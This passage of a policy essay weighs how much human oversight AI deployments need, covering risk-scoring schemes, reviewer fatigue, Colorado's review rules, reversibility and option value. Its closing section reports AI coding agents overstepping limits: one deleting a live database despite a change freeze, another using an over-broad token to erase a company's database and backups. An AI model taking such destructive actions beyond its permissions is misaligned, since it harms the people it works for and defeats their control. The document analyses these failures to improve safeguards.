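The same official also changed some answers, first recording that the project was under intense public scrutiny and replaced a human decision, and later that it was not under such scrutiny and only supported an officer. Both times, the form listed "little to no impact" on claimants' finances. Yet the earlier assessment included an estimate that claimants whom the software wrongly passed over would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. An outside reviewer might have questioned the "little to no impact"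 answer, since these claimants had been out of work.

Two assessments are too few to show how common such problems are, but they do reveal a gap in the checks. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires reviewers to confirm the impact level first and, if they find discrepancies, to stop until the department has dealt with them. But only systems in Levels II to IV are reviewed, so a department that wrongly puts a system in Level I will probably never be told of the error.

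The EU's scheme is likely to err most often on systems that help officials without replacing them. In *When Is a Decision Automated*, Palmiotto (2024) examines automated systems in migration and asylum and argues that the categories in EU law fail to capture this kind of assistance. Under the AI Act, a system for a listed use can escape the high-risk tier if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile anyone. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must document that decision. A tool that ranks asylum files by apparent strength might look preparatory to its provider, though it could strongly influence which applicants an official believes.

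### Bright lines and case-by-case judgment

Lawyers call a requirement a rule if its content is settled in advance, like a speed limit, and a standard if someone has to work out its content in each case, like a duty to drive carefully. Utah's caps on discovery are rules, while the six federal factors are a standard. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS 2026) recommends a standard for AI, under which human oversight would be tailored to the context and "proportionate to the level of risk" that a system poses.

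Rules have the advantage of being predictable. A company that makes hiring software knows before it writes any code that the AI Act will treat the product as high-risk, so it can budget for compliance or build something else. People who have to comply often want this certainty. A witness who had worked on Canada's directive told parliamentarians that those implementing it kept looking for the bar they had to meet, but nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. The directive had a precise rule for assigning levels but left many of the duties at each level vague.

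Rules are also cheaper to apply. Suppose 1,000 deployments need sorting, and 100 of them are dangerous. Full oversight costs $200,000 per deployment. It prevents $1 million in losses at each dangerous deployment and nothing at the others. Two methods are available:

- A questionnaire costs $1,000 per deployment. It identifies 80 of the 100 dangerous deployments and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones.
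- Expert review costs $30,000 per deployment. It identifies 95% of the dangerous deployments and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| Method | Dangerous deployments overseen | Harmless deployments overseen | Cost of sorting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 80 | 90 | $1 million | $45 million |
| Expert review of all | 95 | 18 | $30 million | $42.4 million |
| Questionnaire, then expert review of those flagged | 76 | 2 | $6.1 million | $54.3 million |

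The experts make far fewer mistakes than the crude questionnaire, but having them examine every deployment costs so much that the questionnaire is slightly better overall. Combining the two is better than using either alone, because the experts then examine only 170 deployments. Canada's scheme resembles this combination, with peer review for systems above Level I.

Whether the combination is the better choice depends on how bad the missed cases are. It leaves 24 dangerous deployments without oversight, compared with five if experts review everyone. That is tolerable if each would cause $1 million in losses. But reviewing everyone would be better if oversight could prevent more than about $13.5 million in losses at just one of the 20 deployments the questionnaire misses. A questionnaire that gives most of its points for personal data could easily miss such a deployment.

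Fixed thresholds also give deployers a reason to game their scores. Canada requires a human to make the final decision in Level III but not in Level II, and the boundary lies between 85 and 86 points if the tool rounds to the nearest percentage. Human review of all the claims agent's decisions would cost about $333,000 a month, so scoring one point lower could save a benefits office about $4 million a year. A system with any raw score from 86 to 100 would also drop to Level II if its department earned the mitigation deduction. Documented consultations and audit trails would help the department earn it, although neither makes a wrong decision less likely to reach a claimant.

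An organisation can game the EU's tiers by how it describes its product. A provider that calls its tool a general office assistant avoids duties that would apply if it called the same tool hiring software. The inflated claims in Utah's courts look like a similar response.

Under case-by-case judgment, an expert can ask for slightly more oversight of a slightly riskier system, so duties don't jump at a threshold. Companies still have an incentive to misrepresent their systems, since they can mislead an expert too. A scoring scheme could also avoid the jump by increasing duties gradually. For example, the share of decisions that a human must check might rise from 10% at 40 points to 100% at 100 points, so that one point would change the claims agent's costs by about $5,000 a month.

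Canada has some defences against gaming. Departments must publish their assessments and produce evidence for their answers on request. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that departments confirm their compliance in a signed report. At little cost, the government could also send a random sample of Level I assessments to outside reviewers. If they re-examined one in ten, the government could estimate its misclassification rate, and departments could no longer count on a low score going unchecked.

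## Autonomy and the limits of human review

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision once a system reaches Level III. This requirement protects the public only if that person can tell when the software is wrong and has time to do something about it. Both conditions become harder to meet as AI systems do more on their own.

### Autonomy, capability and permissions

Autonomy is how much a system does between human decisions, and the number of actions it takes is a rough measure. A coding agent that asks before every command takes one action per human decision. If its user approves a forty-step plan, it takes forty. After a manager switches it on, the claims agent makes 100,000 decisions a month without needing another human decision.

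A system's autonomy is separate from its capability and its permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), traces these to different parts of an agent. Much of the capability comes from the underlying model. The software around the model connects it to tools, and any approval checkpoints in that software govern the agent's autonomy. The report also distinguishes capability from reliability, meaning consistent success over repeated trials, and an agent that works unattended needs both.

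A deployer can set autonomy and permissions separately. If the water agent could only read sensors, it might run for a month without supervision and do little damage. If it could open valves but an engineer had to approve each action, it would have dangerous permissions and little autonomy. But the approval step reduces autonomy only if the engineer makes a decision. If the engineer clicks "approve" without reading, the agent has as much autonomy as it would with no approval step.

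Published scales of autonomy measure different things. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what is left for the user to do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) ranks them by how much of the program the model controls.

| Level | What the user does | What the model controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operates: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Nothing beyond its own output |
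| 2 | Collaborates: shares the planning and the work | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| 3 | Consults: gives advice and preferences when asked | Which tools to use, and how |
| 4 | Approves: steps in for risky actions or when the agent is stuck | Which step comes next, and when to stop |
| 5 | Observes: watches, and can switch the agent off | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs |

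The claims agent is at level 5 on the user's scale because nobody approves its decisions. It could still be at level 2 on the other scale if an ordinary program sends it one claim at a time and pays or refuses according to its answer. The user's scale is more useful for judging how much human review a deployment has, while the other is more useful for testing, since a program with two fixed paths can go wrong in fewer ways than one that writes its own code.

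Both scales leave out whether the user still understands what is happening, so an approver who stopped following the agent's work an hour ago is still at level 4. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews criticisms that levels of autonomy neglect changes in context, misplaced trust and loss of situational awareness.

### Longer tasks

Greater autonomy is more useful for longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long skilled people take to do them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models could complete some tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, up from about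 one hour in March 2025. These figures measure capability, mostly on software tasks. A deployer can still make a capable agent stop every five minutes, but few people who delegate 27 hours of work would want to approve every step.

The more steps an AI takes between human decisions, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a 100-step job has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-step job has about a 63% chance. An early mistake can also spoil the steps that follow.

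Human review takes longer as agents do more on their own. If an agent takes 400 actions to finish a job and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, full review takes three hours and twenty minutes, and the agent has to wait each time. Checking only the finished product is quicker, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents may silently edit or delete files, and that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch such errors. More autonomy therefore increases both the value of good oversight and its burden, and a proportionality test has to weigh the two increases against each other.

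### What Article 14 and the Singapore Consensus ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to be commensurate with their risks, their level of autonomy and the context of use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
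- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A mistaken match in those settings could lead to someone being detained, so a government that uses this exception should have to explain why a second check would be too burdensome.

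More autonomous systems do not always need more human review. Manheim and Homewood argue that people can supervise a system in real time only if they understand it and can intervene before harm occurs. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. Likewise, if a water agent adjusts a pump several times a second, a preset limit on the dose would protect the city better than an engineer watching a screen. Manheim and Homewood also object that the Act presents human oversight as effective without giving evidence.

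The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, has more specific guidance on agents. In its companion report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They cite a Singaporean government framework with four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, similarly asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it was on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

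Bengio and colleagues also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which deployers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This suits the claims agent, whose error rate the office can measure within weeks. It works poorly for the water agent, because an agent with a 1% chance of causing a disaster within ten years will almost certainly build up an excellent record, even if that risk is unacceptable. A record of approvals can also mislead, because if reviewers approve requests without reading them, the agent will appear reliable and the deployer will relax the checks further.

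### What review costs at the benefits office

If the benefits office cuts its check of each decision by the claims agent from five minutes to three, each check costs $2 at $40 an hour. Checking all 100,000 decisions then costs $200,000, which equals the agent's entire expected loss, so the checks could break even only if the reviewers made no mistakes.

Suppose instead that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, and that software can pick out the riskiest 20% of decisions, which contain 70% of the errors.

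| | Review every decision | Review the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors among them | 1,000 | 700 |
| Errors caught | 600 | 420 |
| Losses prevented | $120,000 | $84,000 |
| Cost of review | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Net result | −$80,000 | +$44,000 |

Extending review to the other 80% of decisions would cost another $160,000 and prevent only $36,000 in losses. A regulator that required a human to check every decision would make the office spend money that could do far more good elsewhere.

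The gain from reviewing the riskiest decisions depends on how well the software identifies them. If it picked 20% of decisions at random, they would contain only 20% of the errors, and the office would spend $40,000 to prevent $24,000 in losses. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they review, those decisions must contain at least a third of all errors for the review to pay for itself.

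Reviewers can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. Suppose they reverse 1% of the correct decisions they check, and each reversal does $200 of harm. Reviewing everything would then create 990 new errors and remove only 600. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would create 193 new errors, costing $38,600, and the monthly gain would shrink from $44,000 to $5,400. An office that counts only the errors its reviewers catch could be making its decisions worse without knowing it.

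### How well reviewers perform

The 60% catch rate is invented, and experiments suggest that real rates vary widely. People often miss things that seldom appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers searched pictures of objects for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The claims agent's error rate is also 1%. Reading a benefits file is a different task, so the numbers may not carry over, but they give another reason to concentrate review on the riskiest 20% of decisions, where errors are more common, at 3.5%.

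Attention also fades. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four afterwards.

Automation bias can be a bigger problem than inattention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%. If the benefits office's reviewers caught only 20% of errors, checking the riskiest decisions would cost $40,000 and prevent $28,000 in losses. If they caught 46%, the checks would still prevent more in losses than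 they cost.

These experiments lasted hours, whereas a reviewer's job can last years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that reviewers need. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. She observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. A clerk who has only ever checked the agent's work may miss a misread pay slip that a clerk who has decided a thousand claims from scratch might notice. The evidence cited in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper shows more clearly that this harm exists than how large it is.

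Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, outside the laboratory. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if users stopped checking in advance and had more to correct later.

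Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). That rate could result from careful review or from "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a weakness of agents that keep asking for permission. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how many requests deserved a refusal. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of them. At the benefits office, a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of the claims agent's decisions, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

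### Capacity limits and seeded errors

An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding decisions it knows to be wrong to their queue. It removes any they miss before those decisions reach anyone. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At three minutes per error, the test costs $200 a month in review time, plus the cost of inventing the errors. The office could also add correct decisions that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them.

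Seeded errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all misplaced decimal points, reviewers will learn to look for decimal points, and the measured detection rate will be a poor guide to how well they catch subtler errors. Seeding also makes errors more common, which probably improves reviewers' attention, but their performance may drop if the office stops doing it.

The method could be even more valuable for the water agent, whose engineers may never see a real disaster. The utility could mix 100 fake dangerous proposals a month into the 10,000 ordinary ones, using software that cannot pass the fakes on to a valve. The engineers would then see about one dangerous proposal in a hundred instead of one in 100 million. The test would only show whether they recognise dangers that somebody has already thought of.

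Reviewers also need a limit on their workload. Checking 20,000 claims a month at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about six full-time clerks. If a recession doubles the number of claims and the office hires nobody, the clerks must either let a backlog grow or cut each review to 90 seconds. Managers have a reason to prefer the shorter reviews, because a backlog produces complaints and hardly anyone notices hurried review.

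The office could remove that choice by limiting each reviewer to 20 checks per hour and holding any flagged decision until someone is free to examine it. Families waiting for money could then wait longer, and the office should count that delay as part of the burden of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. A clerk might decide a few claims from scratch each day, for example. The office could measure the share of errors reviewers catch to judge whether these steps are worth the staff time.

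### Colorado's rules on meaningful review

Colorado is about to test a legal definition of real review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and public benefits. If the outcome is bad for the person, they can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

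- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the job
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits and inputs, and the main factors behind its output.

A clerk who sees only the claims agent's score and a button would fail this test. The law lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". A contractor that ran the claims agent would seem to qualify, while a government office might argue that it doesn't. The law doesn't cover the water agent because that agent makes no decisions about individuals.

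Deployers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the duty is subject to a proportionality test. The attorney general must write the detailed rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists seven factors: the type of review, the size of the harm, its reversibility, the value of looking at the evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the extra cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified reviewers. As under Rule 26, the factors have no fixed weights, and no single factor is decisive.

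The draft specifies who has to prove what more fully than Rule 26 does. A deployer that refuses a review must show with specific evidence that the review would be unreasonable. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, review is presumed reasonable unless the deployer shows that it is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. In one example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of violations that an investigation had already cleared. Checking that the software worked properly would be pointless because it never had the right facts, so a person has to examine the tenant's evidence.

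The draft also requires that, where feasible, the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Reviewers may not use automated decision-making tools in the review. Deployers must answer within 45 days and keep a written justification and timestamps, which could reveal reviews that took only ten seconds. The draft treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but this provision is weak because a reviewer who decided at random would also reverse many decisions. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would better test whether they default to the system's output, but the draft's rules on review don't require it.

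These details may change. The Department of Law issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months to prepare or for staged deadlines. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules. In late November the law was still due to start on January 1, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

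For the claims agent, review on request could be good value. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour and costs $20, and a wrong decision costs $200 on average. The reviews then pay for themselves if at least one in ten corrects an error. Claimants know their own circumstances, so their requests are a useful guide to where the errors are. But people who are overpaid won't ask, and neither will some who are ill, confused or afraid of the office. Review on request therefore works best when the office also selects cases to check itself.

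### A thousand targets in a day

Military targeting strains human review much more. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received a longer review, because many people can work at once and planners may have examined some targets long before. Half an hour of review for each would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working at all times that day, which an army can supply. To judge the review, one would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected one.

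The cause of the Minab strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

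Having a human make the final decision would not have helped if that person was looking at the same outdated information as the software. Colorado's draft would have a landlord's reviewer consider fresh evidence before a tenant loses a home, and a missile strike seems to need at least as high a standard. The military argument against delay is that it can also kill people, since a launcher that survives for another hour may fire. That can justify a quick decision about a launcher that is about to fire, but it is much less persuasive for a building that will still be there tomorrow. The time allowed for review should therefore depend on each target's urgency. A commander could also limit strikes to the number that reviewers can check against recent evidence.

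### Reasons for review besides catching errors

Some defenders of human review would keep it even where it catches few errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several roles people can have in an automated system, including taking responsibility, making decisions seem legitimate and protecting the dignity of those affected.

One argument for human review is that someone should have to answer for a serious decision, and software cannot be held accountable. But making a clerk answerable achieves little if the clerk had no realistic chance to change the decision. It may even protect the managers who chose the system and set the workload, because the public can blame the clerk instead. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined result provides only a "veneer" of oversight. A fairer arrangement would hold managers responsible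 for giving reviewers enough time, evidence and authority, and hold reviewers responsible for how they use them.

Legitimacy matters most when the state is making the decision. People may accept a refusal more readily if an official who could have decided otherwise has considered their case. Dignity is a related but separate reason for human review. A claimant who explains that the payment on their bank statement was a loan from their sister wants somebody to understand the explanation, and may feel treated like a file if a system merely processes it. Both reasons can apply even when the original decision was right, so counting the errors that review catches leaves them out. Neither reason supports fake review, which misleads claimants about whether anyone has listened.

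These arguments are stronger for review on request than for a quick check of every decision, since most claimants will never know that a clerk spent three minutes on their file. The cost is also modest. Suppose 2,000 claimants a month ask for a half-hour review, the reviews cost $40,000 in total, and they correct 100 errors worth $20,000 in total. The office then pays a net $10 per hearing. A legislature could reasonably decide that a hearing is worth that much, whether or not the claimant turns out to be right.

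## Reversibility and the value of waiting

A claimant gets a hearing only after the office has refused the claim, so the hearing helps only if the office can still correct a mistake. Money that arrives two months late may be enough for one family but useless to another that has already lost its home. How much checking a deployment needs beforehand therefore depends partly on which of its mistakes people can correct afterwards.

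### Four questions about a harm

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, as Sunstein (2008) suggests in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. People can restore even a lost forest, though the cost is sometimes prohibitive. Permanence also matters little unless the harm is serious. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but calls for no special precautions.

A harm can remain after the action that caused it has been reversed. If the claims agent wrongly stops a payment, a clerk can send the money in a minute. But if the landlord has already evicted the family, the payment does not reverse the eviction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing "undo" in terms of consequences, since restoring an old file on one computer does not retract a release that has already gone out.

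*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly what an AI agent has changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A backup can satisfy the first two conditions but cannot undo a disclosure. The table applies the four questions about reversibility to some hard cases.

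| | Can anyone undo it? | How fully? | At what cost? | By what deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted backup | Yes, by copying the original again | Older versions are lost | Usually little | Before the original fails |
| Leaked medical record | No, once someone has read it | Readers can delete copies but not forget | Compensation at most | Before an outsider opens it |
| Published AI model | Only by removing the download page | Existing copies remain | Little | Before the first download |
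| Wrongly refused benefit | Yes, by paying the money | An eviction or missed treatment may remain | The payment, plus interest | Before the rent is due |

Deleting a backup does no immediate harm, but it can make a later mistake permanent. It therefore needs a stricter check than its immediate effect alone would suggest.

Small reversible actions can also add up to a lasting change. Suppose the water agent draws slightly more from a coastal well each day. An engineer could reverse any one day's decision the next morning, but after a year seawater may have seeped in and spoiled the well for decades. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and the agent must stop and ask for new authorization when its total reaches a limit. This would catch an agent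 that makes many slightly irreversible changes. But if each day's pumping scored zero, the total would never reach the limit, so the utility would also need to cap the total amount of water drawn.

### What an irreversible decision gives up

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, identified a loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, once they know more about its worth. If they allow logging now, they can't undo it when they learn more. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value" or "quasi-option value".

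The same reasoning applies to an AI deployment. Suppose a deployment gains $1 million in the first period. In the second period it either gains $3 million or loses $4 million, with even odds, and the organisation learns which at the start of that period.

| Plan | First period | Second period, good news | Second period, bad news | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with no way to stop | 1 | 3 | −4 | 0.5 |
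| Wait, and deploy only on good news | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Deploy, and stop on bad news | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |

Deploying now with no way to stop is worth 0.5, and never deploying is worth 0, so a simple balancing test that compares only these two options favors deploying. The test leaves out waiting, which is worth 1 more than deploying now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, traces the mistake to analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their average, and admits having done the same. Here the average for the second period is a loss of 0.5, but an organisation that can still choose can take the gain of 3 and avoid the loss of 4. The argument holds even if the organisation is indifferent to risk.

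A reliable way to stop raises the value of the best plan from 1.5 to 2.5, so it is worth 1 to the organisation. Partial reversibility can also justify going ahead. If stopping still leaves a loss of r when the news is bad, the plan is worth 2.5 − r/2, which is better than waiting as long as r is below 2. In this example, the organisation can reasonably go ahead if it could avoid or undo more than half of the loss.

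Few estimates exist of how large option value is in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of the average amount they would pay. Neither result is much evidence about AI, but the difference between them suggests that a regulator should estimate option value case by case rather than add a standard premium.

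### When waiting is a mistake

Waiting is valuable only if it brings information. If the organisation knew no more in the second period than in the first, it would expect to lose 0.5 by deploying then, so it would not deploy. Waiting would be worth nothing, and deploying at once would be worth 0.5. For waiting to be the better plan, its chance of revealing the answer would have to exceed one in three. A regulator who orders a delay should therefore be able to say what the organisation will learn from it. A utility that leaves the water agent switched off for a year learns nothing unless it spends the year on something like simulator tests.

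In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier finds that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Similarly, a benefits office may learn how claimants react to an AI agent's letters only by sending some.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Sunstein points out that every option may carry irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use, for example, could increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks too. For AI, the clearest case is a patient who goes untreated because deployment was delayed. Suppose the deployment is software that finds strokes on brain scans, and the patients it would save raise the first-period gain from 1 to 3. Deploying with no way to stop is then worth 2.5, while waiting is still worth 1.5. The two plans are worth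 the same when the first-period gain is 2. A faulty system could also kill patients, so a hospital can't decide by treating only the risk of deploying or only the risk of waiting as irreversible.

### When monitoring can replace approval

The value of 2.5 in the example depends on timing. The bad news has to arrive, and someone has to act on it, before the loss of 4 occurs. Monitoring can therefore replace prior approval only if

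time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose contaminated water takes six hours to reach homes. A laboratory test that takes a day cannot replace an engineer's approval of dangerous actions. A sensor that sounds an alarm within five minutes might, if an engineer can reliably close a valve in another ten and flush the pipe before anyone drinks from it. Even the slowest failures must be caught and corrected in time. If engineers usually notice a fault within an hour but take a week to notice one in ten, monitoring does not protect against that tenth.

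Suppose landlords begin evictions after 60 days of missed rent, and the benefits office takes 90 days to decide appeals. Appeals alone would then come too late for many tenants. The office could review refusals before it stops any payments, or it could keep paying until it has decided the appeal. Continued payments would help tenants cover their rent while they wait, though the office may never recover some of the money if the appeal fails.

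A request for permission gives no control if the agent has already taken an irreversible action, and Zhu and Cai call such a request notification. A stop button has a similar weakness, because it prevents further damage but does not repair what the agent has already done. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, which is difficult when agents face unfamiliar situations.

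### Ways to keep mistakes reversible

Deployers can often meet the timing condition more cheaply by making harm slower or smaller than by hiring people to watch for it.

An undo window keeps the old data, or holds back the new action, for a fixed time. If a cloud service keeps deleted files for 48 hours, a daily check is enough to catch a mistaken deletion. Without the window, someone has to approve every deletion in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends related features for agents that operate computers, including drafts, recycle bins and dry runs, which show what an action would do without carrying it out. A window helps only if someone checks for mistakes while it is open. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening may close before anyone is back at work.

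With staged release, an organisation starts with a few users or sites and expands if all goes well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes staged deployment among its safety measures, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Staging is most valuable when an organisation can learn only from use. Suppose this is true in the two-period example, and that the organisation cannot withdraw the system from any site where it has started. Waiting is then worth nothing and deploying everywhere is worth 0.5. Starting at a tenth of the sites is worth

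10% × 0.5 + 90% × 1.5 = 1.4

This assumes that a tenth of the sites is enough to reveal the problem. That is plausible for the claims agent, which makes errors every day, but not for the water agent.

A spending limit caps the damage an agent can do between checks. If an agent that buys supplies can spend at most $5,000 a day, and a manager checks the accounts weekly, the agent can waste no more than $35,000 before anyone looks. A company that can tolerate that loss doesn't need a daily review. The limit has to apply to total daily spending, or the agent could make a hundred payments that are each just small enough to pass.

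A deployer can also reserve human approval for irreversible actions. If 0.8% of the water agent's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an engineer would approve 80 a month instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, the monthly cost would fall from about $33,000 to $267, and approval fatigue would be less of a problem. The true share at a water utility could be much higher. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that the share of reversible actions in a task depends on the agent's tools, so a deployer can know it before the task begins. The deployer can also raise that share by taking tools away.

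Nannini and colleagues recommend that while an action awaits approval, the agent suspend only the steps that depend on it and carry on with the rest. Once a person has decided, the agent should check the suspended steps against current conditions before continuing.

The savings may be smaller in practice. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule based on reversibility to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or about 22%. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have required it for 1,895, so the reversibility rule saved no effort. It did better against attacks, flagging the harmful action in all 29 cases where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. It caught the other 11 only because it treated web visits as a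 possible way to leak data.

People also disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a second rating, 75 kept their original one and 67 moved to a less reversible class. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could undo it. A regulator that reduces oversight for "reversible" actions should therefore ask the deployer to show that it can reverse them.

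### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent evidently could still make them. Removing its permission to write to the live database would have enforced the freeze.

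On April 24, 2026, a coding agent made a single call to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company that serves car rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It was working in a separate test environment when it hit a problem with its login credentials. Techzine reports that it then used an access token, or digital key, that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad permissions.

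The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody watching could realistically have stopped it. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a database through the website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. A narrower token or a required human approval could have prevented the deletion, and an undo window would have made it easy to reverse. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups.

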